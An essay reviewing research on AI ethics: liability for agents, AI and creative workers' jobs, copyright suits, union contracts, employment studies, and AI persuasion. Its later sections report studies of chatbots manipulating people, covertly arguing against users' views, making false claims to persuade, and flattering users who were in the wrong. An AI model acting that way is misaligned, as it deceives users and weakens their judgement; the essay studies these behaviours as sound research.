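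The first two arguments are weaker than the third. A rule can name one organisation that must answer for harm, as the welfare office must. An agent's speed makes its mistakes harder to catch, but it also gives a company more reason to restrict the agent's permissions in advance. The law does have gaps, however, as the European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, and serious enforcement of its AI Act has slipped to 2027 or 2028.

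Even good laws and complete logs may fail when no single decision looks wrong. Chan and colleagues imagined an agent that screens, interviews and hires people for years, with a bias that shows only when somebody compares many companies. Suppose 500 small firms use the same agent, and it hires 8% of applicants under 50 and 6% of equally qualified older ones. A firm with 50 applicants in each group would expect to hire four younger people and three older ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Across all the firms, the agent hires 2,000 younger people and 1,500 older ones. A regulator could detect the bias, which no rejected applicant could prove from one firm's records, by combining the logs of all 500 firms, but it would then hold the job histories of 50,000 people.

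## Whether AI displaces creative and knowledge workers

Scholars in and around AI ethics disagree about whether AI reduces the number of jobs, and why. Suppose a games company buys an image generator and dismisses six of its ten illustrators. The generator may have become good enough to do their work, or the managers may have decided to spend less on illustration and put up with whatever it produces.

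Someone who doubts AI's capabilities can still accept that job losses depend mainly on employers' decisions. Managers can dismiss people because they believe exaggerated advertising, or use AI as an excuse for cuts they would have made anyway. If employers' decisions are the main cause, workers need contracts and laws that restrict those decisions. If job losses depend mainly on what AI can do, people need to know which tasks it will be able to do next. Neither explanation can be complete, because employers decide whether to dismiss people, but they cannot sell generated pictures that customers refuse to buy.

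### Consent, credit and pay for artists

Harry Jiang, Lauren Brown and colleagues, including Gebru, Hanna and working artists, set out artists' complaints in *AI Art and its Impact on Artists* (AIES 2023). They argued that image generators are not artists, because art is a way for people to communicate their experience. They described artists losing income, having their work plagiarised and suffering damage to their reputations. These harms can occur even if the generator is bad at art, since an illustrator loses a commission when a client accepts a cheap imitation. They called for a law requiring companies to disclose their training data, and for tools that help artists keep their pictures out of it.

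A year later, the philosopher Trystan Goetze (2024) examined the protesters' central claim in a FAccT paper, *AI Art is Theft*. Goetze sets aside the argument that machine-made pictures are not art, since a critic had dismissed photography in nearly the same words in 1865. The paper asks what the protesters mean by theft, and rejects several answers. Nobody has physically taken a painting, and generators only rarely reproduce a picture from their training data. Imitating a style does more damage. Stable Diffusion users found that they got better fantasy scenes by adding the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski's name to their prompts, and he and others say that demand for their commissioned work then fell. But beginners also imitate artists they admire, so imitation cannot be what makes every use of a generator theft.

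Goetze concludes that the companies steal labour. The argument comes from John Locke, who held that people own their labour and therefore own what they make by working on materials they have a right to use. An artist's materials are ideas, stories and techniques, which belong to nobody, so the artist owns the finished picture. A company that collects billions of these pictures to build a product is like a baker who uses wheat taken from a farmer's field, because both work on materials they have no right to use.

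One objection to calling AI training theft is that artists also learn from pictures they do not own. The Electronic Frontier Foundation says that an image generator learns to respond to a prompt by seeing enough images, much as people do. If learning from a picture were theft, nearly all art would involve theft. Training also differs from taking a farmer's wheat because the artist still has the picture afterward.

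Goetze makes two replies, the first of which is about consent. Artists who post their work expect other people to learn from it, so a student need not ask permission. They did not expect companies to use it to build image generators, and most did not know that anyone was collecting it for this purpose. Similarly, someone who tells Facebook where she works so that friends can find her has not agreed to let advertisers use the information.

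This is a good answer for pictures that artists posted before 2022. It is weaker for later ones, because illustrators now know that companies collect pictures from the web, and a company could say that anyone who still posts has accepted this. Goetze could answer that people do not consent to a practice merely by learning that they cannot prevent it, particularly if they have to show their work online to find clients. That is convincing, but it relies more on the artists' lack of alternatives than on what they expected.

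The second reply is that a human artist studies a limited number of works and paints slowly, while a generator draws on its whole training set and can produce pictures fast enough to crowd out human artists. The gains go to large technology companies, and the losses fall on people who were already badly paid. Goetze thinks royalties would not remove the injustice, because the artists would still lose opportunities to work.

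Displacing illustrators is a separate wrong from using their work without consent, and fixing one may not fix the other. A company that trained a generator only on pictures it had licensed would have stolen nothing, but it could still undercut the same illustrators. The demand for credit is a third issue, and Goetze is doubtful about it. Some online communities ban generated pictures because the makers do not name their sources, but people don't normally expect painters to list theirs either.

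Some artists now resist AI training on their work instead of waiting for companies to ask permission. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who refuse generative AI, describes data strikes, in which people delete or withhold their work, and data poisoning, in which they share material meant to spoil the training. Fan fiction writers have done both, in some cases by writing sexually explicit stories. However, professionals who withhold their work also keep clients from finding it.

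### The copyright suits

Goetze's argument is ethical, but American judges have to decide a narrower question, which is whether a use made without permission counts as "fair use" under copyright law. They consider, among other things, whether the new use has a different purpose from the original and whether it harms the market for the original. On 29 August, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) showed 138 suits against AI companies.

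Few of these have produced a ruling on training. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, listed three in July:

- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a court in Delaware decided that a company could not freely use another firm's legal material to build a research tool.
- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, but that building a general library from pirated copies was not. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) welcomed the distinction as a nuanced path through the subject.
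- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors.

Meta's victory was narrow. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), the judge found Meta's use so different in purpose that the authors needed to win decisively on market harm, but they offered no evidence of it. Contreras takes the decision to mean that training is usually not fair use and that Meta won because the authors' lawyers argued badly.

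The two California judges, who ruled two days apart in June 2025, also disagreed about whether a model that learns from books takes something from their authors. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well will produce competing books. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a model, unlike a schoolchild, is a product that one person can use to generate countless competing works. Goetze makes a similar point about scale. If other judges follow Chhabria, evidence that AI reduces authors' sales could decide whether training is lawful.

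Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that Anthropic settled the *Bartz* case for $1.5 billion and that a court approved the settlement in July 2026. The sum is large because the class consisted of authors and publishers of several hundred thousand books. Divided among the 5.85 billion captioned images in LAION-5B, a widely used collection, it would come to about 26 cents an image. A court victory might therefore establish that illustrators should be paid without giving them much income.

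Attention has since moved to New York, where a judge is considering a group of cases against OpenAI. CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026), published by a technology industry association, calls them the most important opportunity yet to resolve whether AI training is fair use, and argues that it is. Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told the court that companies already sell licences for AI training, so taking work without one deprives owners of income. Butterick (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight suits, noted in *Big AI to humanity* in September that the US government has sided with the AI companies.

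Mills, writing for a small news site, also reported that a federal appeals court ruled on 29 September that training is not fair use where a licensing market exists or is emerging. Even if the report is accurate, the decision would bind courts in only three states and the US Virgin Islands. Williams (2026) still described the question as unsettled on 5 November in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. The illustrators filed their own case, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, in January 2023. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* said at the start of 2026 that motions that could decide the case were due that year.

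A victory for copyright owners would not always help the people who did the work. A film studio usually owns the scripts it commissions, so it could license them to an AI company and keep the money. Screenwriters have dealt with this problem through their union.

### What Hollywood's unions negotiated

In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck for 148 days, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA for 118. Restrictions on AI were among their main demands. Both unions won rules on what studios must pay for and whose permission they need, but not a ban on AI.

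The Writers Guild's guide to its agreement says that AI is not a writer and that nothing it produces counts as literary material. Studios pay less for a rewrite than for an original script, so without this rule a producer could generate a poor screenplay, hire someone to fix it, and pay only for a rewrite. Under the rule, that person is the first writer and earns the full fee. A company must also tell writers if it gives them AI-generated material, and cannot require them to use AI.

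The actors' agreement concerned digital replicas of performers. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, a producer who wants to use a replica must describe the intended use and get the actor's specific consent, which cannot be hidden in the standard terms. If the replica appears in the film it was made for, the actor's pay generally depends on how many days the actor would have needed to film the scenes in person. A producer who names two performers in a prompt, asking a generator for one's eyes and the other's nose, must bargain with both. Greg Rutkowski had no comparable right when strangers typed his name into Stable Diffusion, and he got the company behind it to disable the function only by objecting in public.

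These rules reduce what a studio can save by replacing people with AI, so the unions did not have to predict how good the technology would become. A studio saves little by generating a first draft if it must still pay the next writer in full, or by copying an actor if it must still pay for the days she would have worked.

Both unions negotiated new four-year agreements in 2026. The writers kept their earlier protections. According to WGA's summary, a company must also notify the union if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial system, and the union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment. The clause does not set a price or let writers refuse. WGA (2026) announced on 24 April that members had approved the agreement with 90.38% of the vote. Only 4,738 of more than 11,000 members voted, compared with about 9,000 after the strike, according to Screen Daily.

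The actors then took up the issue of synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters not based on any recognisable person. Tilly Norwood, an invented actress, had caused an outcry in 2025. Observers expected the union to demand a "Tilly Tax", which would charge a production using such a character what a human would have earned. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the studios would not consider it, saying their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

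Instead, the studios promised to keep using human performers "overwhelmingly". A producer may put a synthetic performer in a role that a union actor could play only if it brings "significant additional value", and must first notify the union and bargain with it. If they disagree, the union can take the case to arbitration and seek more than the actor's fee in damages. The contract does not define this value, but it requires the producer to show an advantage over both a real actor in person and a digital replica of that actor. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, says that synthetic performers and digital replicas can do almost the same things, and that the main difference is that a replica is of a real person, who must consent and be paid. A producer would therefore struggle to justify a synthetic performer by what it can do.

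He also expects each dispute to take about a month, which is a long time to hold up a shoot. But the deterrent depends on how arbitrators interpret an undefined phrase, and a studio that wins one case will use the same argument again. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, 91.42% of members who voted approved the deal, on a turnout of 19.25%.

The agreements protect people who have a union strong enough to stop production. Most illustrators are freelancers, and American competition law generally prevents them from bargaining together over prices. Goetze points out that low-paid workers in East Asia do much of the world's animation and game art, and a Hollywood contract does not cover them.

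A contract also cannot guarantee work. The WGA attributed the strain on its health fund partly to the rising cost of care and partly to an "industry contraction" that had reduced the number of jobs. Writers' employment was lower in 2026 than in 2022, but it would be wrong to assume that AI caused the decline.

### The jobs that remain, and the workers behind the models

Counting lost jobs also misses what happens to the people who keep theirs. *Generative AI and Labor*, a 2024 primer by Aiha Nguyen and Alexandra Mateescu of Data & Society, examines how employers use the technology to change the value of work. A translator who once earned a full fee for a translation may now get a lower rate for correcting a machine's version, even if the corrections take almost as long. A job count would not show this loss because she is still employed. The writers' rule about first drafts prevents this kind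 of loss in Hollywood.

Sociologists have a long-standing explanation for it. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that managers divide skilled jobs into planning, which a few people do, and simple steps, which lower-paid workers can do, a process he called deskilling. On this account, a machine can displace a craftsman without matching his skill, by making his part of the work simple enough for somebody with less bargaining power to do.

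People can also lose a skill they still need. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found a growth 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. They were not randomly assigned to use AI, and other changes at the clinics could explain part of the fall. Employers can attribute job losses to AI even if it works poorly, but this loss of skill, if real, happened because the tool worked well and gave doctors less reason to search carefully themselves.

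Surveillance adds to employers' power because they can reuse the records it produces. The Writers Guild tells members to refuse if a studio asks to have AI transcribe a pitch meeting. In a pitch, a writer describes an idea in the hope of being hired, and a transcript turns that conversation into written material, which the studio would normally have to pay for. Employers who record office workers' calls and screens could similarly use the recordings to train an agent to do those workers' jobs.

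AI ethics researchers have also examined what the jobs created by building AI are like. In January 2023, *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognise such content. They took home about $1.30 to $2 an hour, and several described lasting distress. A company can describe its system as automatic while depending on such workers. Its customers seldom hear of them because they usually work for a contractor in another country.

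The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects. To build it, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI recruited 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work. Mazeika and colleagues report paying an average of $41 a project, while the projects in the finished collection have an average price of $632.60. Unlike the illustrators whose work is in the image datasets, these freelancers agreed and were paid, and their original clients had already paid them once. But they sold the work for a small fraction of its price, and companies can now use it to see how close agents are to replacing them.

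### What agents can do with a freelance job

Each of the index's 240 projects includes a client's brief, the files needed to do the work, and a human professional's finished work. The projects span fields including 3D animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the most expensive cost more than $10,000. An agent gets the same brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and count it as a success if a reasonable client would accept it and it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's does.

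The evaluators judge the work as a whole because checklists proved misleading. A logo can satisfy every item on a list and still look amateurish. The evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time on whether a piece of work was acceptable.

The best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. A client could now give an agent the whole job and get acceptable work on about two projects in five. The increase is far too large to dismiss as advertising, and it removes one reason to think that employers who replace freelancers must be deceiving themselves.

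The 41.3% rate applies only to the projects in the collection, not to all remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to a client, projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and projects that evaluators could not easily inspect in a browser, such as the back end of a web service. Some of the omitted work is harder for an agent and some may be easier. The rate also counts a $50 project and a $5,000 one equally. If all the successes were in the cheaper half of the collection, they would account for less than a seventh of its total value.

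Most employees also do more than a series of separate projects. Narayanan, who generally predicts slow change in his slides on AI as normal technology, gives the example of radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because computers would read scans better within five years. Official projections still show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, which would explain why a machine can take over many of the tasks without taking over the job. He does not claim that radiologists have a specific ability that AI lacks.

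Fernández-Macías says that AI now reaches practically every occupation, but that it replaces the work of carrying out instructions, not of deciding what to do. He thinks employers are already reluctant to let opaque systems organise work. That may protect a department head better than junior employees who mostly carry out instructions.

### Studies of employment

The best-known evidence of lost jobs concerns such junior employees. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, based on monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could affect, then tracked employment by age. Among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, which include software development and customer service, employment had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative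 to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, rather than to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm at the same time to account for two other possible explanations, higher interest rates and technology companies' over-hiring during the pandemic. The method ignores a cut of a tenth to every department, but it still picks up a decision to stop hiring beginners in particular. Managers might make that decision because AI does beginners' work, because they expect it to soon, or because beginners are the easiest people to do without. Exposure also describes an occupation, so it does not show whether a particular firm used AI.

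Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces about their use of AI chatbots for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). The surveys, conducted in late 2023 and 2024, covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including journalism, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their time. Some workers also gained tasks, such as teachers who now had to check whether pupils had used a chatbot for their homework.

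These results are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the American study found its effect among people starting their careers, while the Danish study mainly compared people who already had jobs. A firm can hire three graduates instead of five and still keep all its existing staff on the same pay and hours. Denmark's labour market also differs from America's, and the Danish surveys ended before companies sold agents that could work for long stretches.

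In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard used CVs and job advertisements covering 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopting firms fell relative to other firms, while senior employment did not. Most of the difference came from slower hiring and little from dismissals. Tracking adoption brings the evidence closer to actual use of AI, but firms choose whether to adopt it, and some may have advertised for AI specialists because they had already decided to manage with fewer juniors.

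Freelance work is a simpler case because clients can stop buying it without dismissing anybody or reorganising a department. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared freelancers on Upwork in 2023. After ChatGPT's release, those offering affected services such as writing and editing got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less than others. Designers saw similar effects after the release of image generators. Highly rated freelancers did no better than the rest. The losses were modest, but they appeared within months, when chatbots were far weaker than today's models.

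The decline among young workers also came early. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported it, even the best agents failed at nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index. But a firm can hire fewer juniors without having an agent that can complete a 12-hour project. If three experienced programmers each work a third faster, they can do the work of four. The early models could already help with code, and the index largely leaves out the kind of programming they helped with most.

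### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Company announcements seem to offer more direct evidence, though employers can overstate or understate AI's role in job cuts. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers cited AI for about 55,000 of the roughly 1.2 million cuts they announced in 2025.

An employer has reasons to blame AI for layoffs that have another cause, since investors may welcome a company that is becoming more efficient and punish one whose sales are falling. A company that cites AI may mean that software already does the work, that managers hope it will, or that salaries are being cut to pay for data centres. Only the first is displacement by a capable machine. Companies may also conceal displacement by replacing people and calling it restructuring to avoid a quarrel with staff, or they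 may leave vacancies unfilled without announcing it. The Harvard results suggest that slower hiring, which a count of layoffs leaves out, is the larger part of the effect.

Companies can cut jobs before AI can do the work well, as the Swedish payments company Klarna did. In February 2024 it said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, and it had largely stopped hiring. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that putting too much weight on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people for customer service again. The assistant did handle many enquiries, but neither Klarna's first announcement nor its job cuts were a reliable measure of how much of the work it could do well.

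### A test that could separate the explanations

Researchers would learn more from comparing cases in which ability and employers' motives point in different directions:

| What to compare | If ability drives job loss | If employers' decisions drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Work that agents learned to do during 2026, and similar work at which they still fail | Jobs disappear mainly where agents now succeed, and after they begin to | Jobs disappear in both, or disappeared before agents could do the work |
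| Firms with the same tools but different financial pressures | The cuts are similar | Firms under more pressure cut more |
| Firms a year after they replaced staff | The quality of the work holds up | Quality drops, and the firms rehire or overload the people who stayed |

The comparison between kinds of work is the most informative, because agents improved so quickly. Suppose that during 2026 agents became able to produce acceptable logos but still failed at architectural drawings. If clients soon commissioned fewer logos but as many drawings as before, the sceptics' explanation would be hard to defend. If commissions for both fell equally, the agents' new ability could not explain the fall in drawings, and researchers would have to look at budgets, expectations and market conditions.

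Union contracts provide another check. If studios covered by the actors' agreement keep hiring actors while similar productions elsewhere switch to synthetic performers, bargaining has made a difference. That would not show that synthetic performers act badly, since a contract can stop an employer from using them even if they act well.

Much of the data for the first comparison already exists. Mazeika and colleagues based their categories mainly on Upwork's, and Upwork has data on how many jobs clients post in each category and what they pay. Researchers would also need the agents' scores for each category, because an overall rate of 41.3% does not show which freelancers now compete with agents.

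## How much AI can persuade, and what makes persuasion wrong

By 2026, chatbots were better at changing people's minds in text conversations than professionals such as canvassers and charity fundraisers, at least when researchers paid people to take part. Scholars disagree about how much this matters outside an experiment. Some see a new danger to elections and to people's judgement, and others see another panic like those over earlier media. Scholars also have to explain when persuasion wrongs someone, since some persuasion is acceptable, as when a doctor talks a patient out of smoking.

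### Rational persuasion and manipulation

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define persuasion as influence that a person could in theory resist. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken people's control over their own decisions. An appeal to emotion isn't always manipulative, because feelings can be relevant to a good decision.

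Daniel Susser, a co-author of the 2024 definition, had earlier defined manipulation as intentional and covert. The 2024 definition requires only that a chatbot's output be likely to have a manipulative effect, so a chatbot can manipulate someone even if nobody meant it to.

El-Sayed and colleagues separate harm in the outcome of persuasion from harm in the process. AI companies mostly try to prevent bad outcomes, for instance by forbidding text that encourages self-harm. This works in clear cases, but the same advice can help one person and hurt another. Counting calories can bring one user to a healthy weight and make an underweight user ill. Process harm comes from the manipulation itself, because manipulating someone disrespects her ability to think for herself, whatever she ends up doing.

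Suppose a fitness app's chatbot wants a user to record her meals:

| Sentence in the message | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Writing down your meals helps many people notice how much they eat." | Rational, if there is good evidence for it | Good for a user who overeats, dangerous for one who is already underweight |
| "Nearly everyone your age does it." | Manipulative, because the chatbot invented it to make her conform | May push either user into starting |
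| "Start today and I promise you'll feel great by June." | Manipulative, because nothing supports the promise | Harmless if she ignores it, but she may blame herself if June comes and she feels no better |

A developer does not need to know anything about the user to train the chatbot not to write the last two sentences, but judging the first requires knowing her weight. This is a practical reason to look at the process of persuasion, but doing so does not protect the underweight user, because an honest argument could still persuade her.

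El-Sayed and colleagues list the mechanisms a developer could target. Some are openly hostile, such as threats and scapegoating. Others, such as politeness, flattery and human-like traits, build trust, which helps both honest and dishonest persuaders. They also expect manipulation to make bad outcomes more likely, because people make worse choices when someone exploits their biases.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested this on 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India. The team included El-Sayed and Laura Weidinger, who had complained that too few evaluations studied people using AI. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told one version to use manipulative techniques and another not to deceive anyone. A control group read one-sided cards instead.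 The chatbot could change beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict whether it succeeded.

So a company cannot estimate the harm by counting manipulative tricks. The tricks are still morally objectionable, whether or not they work, but there is now less reason to expect that preventing them would also prevent many bad outcomes. By the time the study came out, Google DeepMind (2026) had already added harmful manipulation, on an exploratory basis, to the dangerous capabilities it tracks under its safety framework.

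### An old fear about new media

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) gave the best-known sceptical argument against fears that generative AI would make misinformation more plentiful, better in quality and tailored to each reader. They argued that false stories were already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user read very few of them. Most of the readers belonged to a small group who went looking for such stories, often strong partisans or people who distrusted institutions. If these readers already find as much as they want, doubling the supply changes little.

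They gave similar answers on the quality and tailoring of misinformation. Forgers have had Photoshop for decades, and most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets, where they would never see a better forgery. AI can also improve reliable news, which is so much more common that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance. Tailored messages still have to reach people, which costs more than writing the messages.

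They acknowledged two limits to the argument. Their evidence came mostly from rich democracies, and they set aside, as speculation, chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them.

The 2024 elections mostly proved them right. Simon and Altay, in *Generative AI and elections*, again called the fears overblown. Kapoor and Narayanan looked at 78 pieces of AI-made political content from that year's elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. Foreign governments also had little success. OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models described five. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was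 replying.

But this evidence concerns what people publish. Conversations with chatbots leave no public trace, and they seem to persuade better than posts or advertisements. During the 2024 American campaign, researchers had voters chat for about six minutes with a bot that supported one candidate. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris, and Harris supporters more than two towards Trump. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on this research, estimates that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. The figures are not quite comparable, since a voter can like a candidate four points more and still vote against her.

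### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the largest experiment. In it, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

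Bigger models persuaded people more, but training and instructions made a larger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers predicted a model would gain from a hundred times the computing power. They also had a second model guess which of a dozen or more draft replies would work best, and sent that one. This made a small open model at least as persuasive as the earlier GPT-4o, so a group with little money could build an equally persuasive model. Telling the model about the user added less than a point, which supports the sceptics' doubts about tailored propaganda.

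Giving facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies tested. It worked 27% better than simply telling the model to be persuasive, and it also beat storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values. But it made some models less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o used this strategy, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, a chatbot made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six to seven, were inaccurate. The average chatbot made 5.6, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

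Chatbots were more persuasive when they made more claims, but making more claims apparently also made them less accurate. The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have helped, since one model that the researchers told to make things up was no more persuasive as a result.

One possible remedy is to instruct chatbots to say only accurate things. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Chatbots allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower people's belief in a conspiracy theory, and the instruction made them much worse at promoting it. But a chatbot that says only accurate things can still choose which facts to present. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes a warning that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

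In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, much of the same group (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots against skilled people. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them to prepare, with prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters studied what the AI would have said in their place and tried again.

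| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 14 |

The AI won by writing more than the debaters did. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, the number of claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters.

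It is hard to say whether making 37 claims in 15 minutes counts as rational persuasion. The claims are facts and evidence, or appear to be, but participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up, and false claims left them feeling just as well informed as true ones. El-Sayed and colleagues say that an argument in technical language the listener cannot follow is manipulation disguised as reason. The same could apply to claims made faster than anyone can check them. An honest expert can talk fast without manipulating anyone, but a developer who trains a chatbot to make as many claims as possible, knowing that readers cannot spot the false ones, comes close to manipulation.

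Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Yet giving facts about the issue, which is among the best ways to change opinions, was the least effective of eight ways to get a signature. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among people who had not. Chatbots may therefore be more useful for getting a campaign's own supporters to act than the studies of opinion suggest.

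### Outside the experiment

People in these studies had agreed to talk, and the effects faded. Five to ten months later, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had argued with the AI or with human persuaders. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. Some months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

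Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. He gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, it quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted views by the equivalent of one percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

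So AI can persuade people, but only when it has the opportunity. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument. This is a good reason not to expect landslides, but if the one-point effect is real, a company with 100 million users could sway a million of its existing users. By El-Sayed and colleagues' standard, the stealthy chatbot, not the open one, wrongs people because it conceals what it is doing, even though it hardly changed anyone's mind. Someone who considers only outcomes would worry more about the open conversation.

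By contrast, campaigns in the 2026 American midterms had to find their voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that some were using AI text messages to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them. According to Tadepalli, only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbots. At that rate, a campaign that texts 100,000 people gets 1,700 replies, and even if one in ten of those people changes sides, it gains only 170 votes. Tadepalli adds that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls predicted. That is weaker evidence, because many other things affect elections and advertisements differ from conversations.

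In 2023, Felix Simon and his co-authors doubted that AI would make messages more persuasive. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), he accepts that it does, and says that five years ago he would not have expected a chatbot to beat seasoned campaigners at raising money. He now calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting attention the hard part. He cites an estimate that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is modest because the campaign still has to pay to reach people. His conclusion is much the same as in 2023, but it now depends almost entirely on how hard it is to get people to listen.

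Getting people to listen is less of an obstacle when they start the conversation themselves. Just before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans were asking chatbots about the election, and that the chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. Which chatbot people use may matter too. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven leading models were all more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models generally the most persuasive and Grok the least. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to such models, their makers could still decide which positions the models would argue for.

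### Flattery and companions

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than humans did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

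Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a franker one. Those who used the flattering chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person less, which may be part of the reason. The study measured people's intentions just after the chat, so it cannot show how many friendships suffered.

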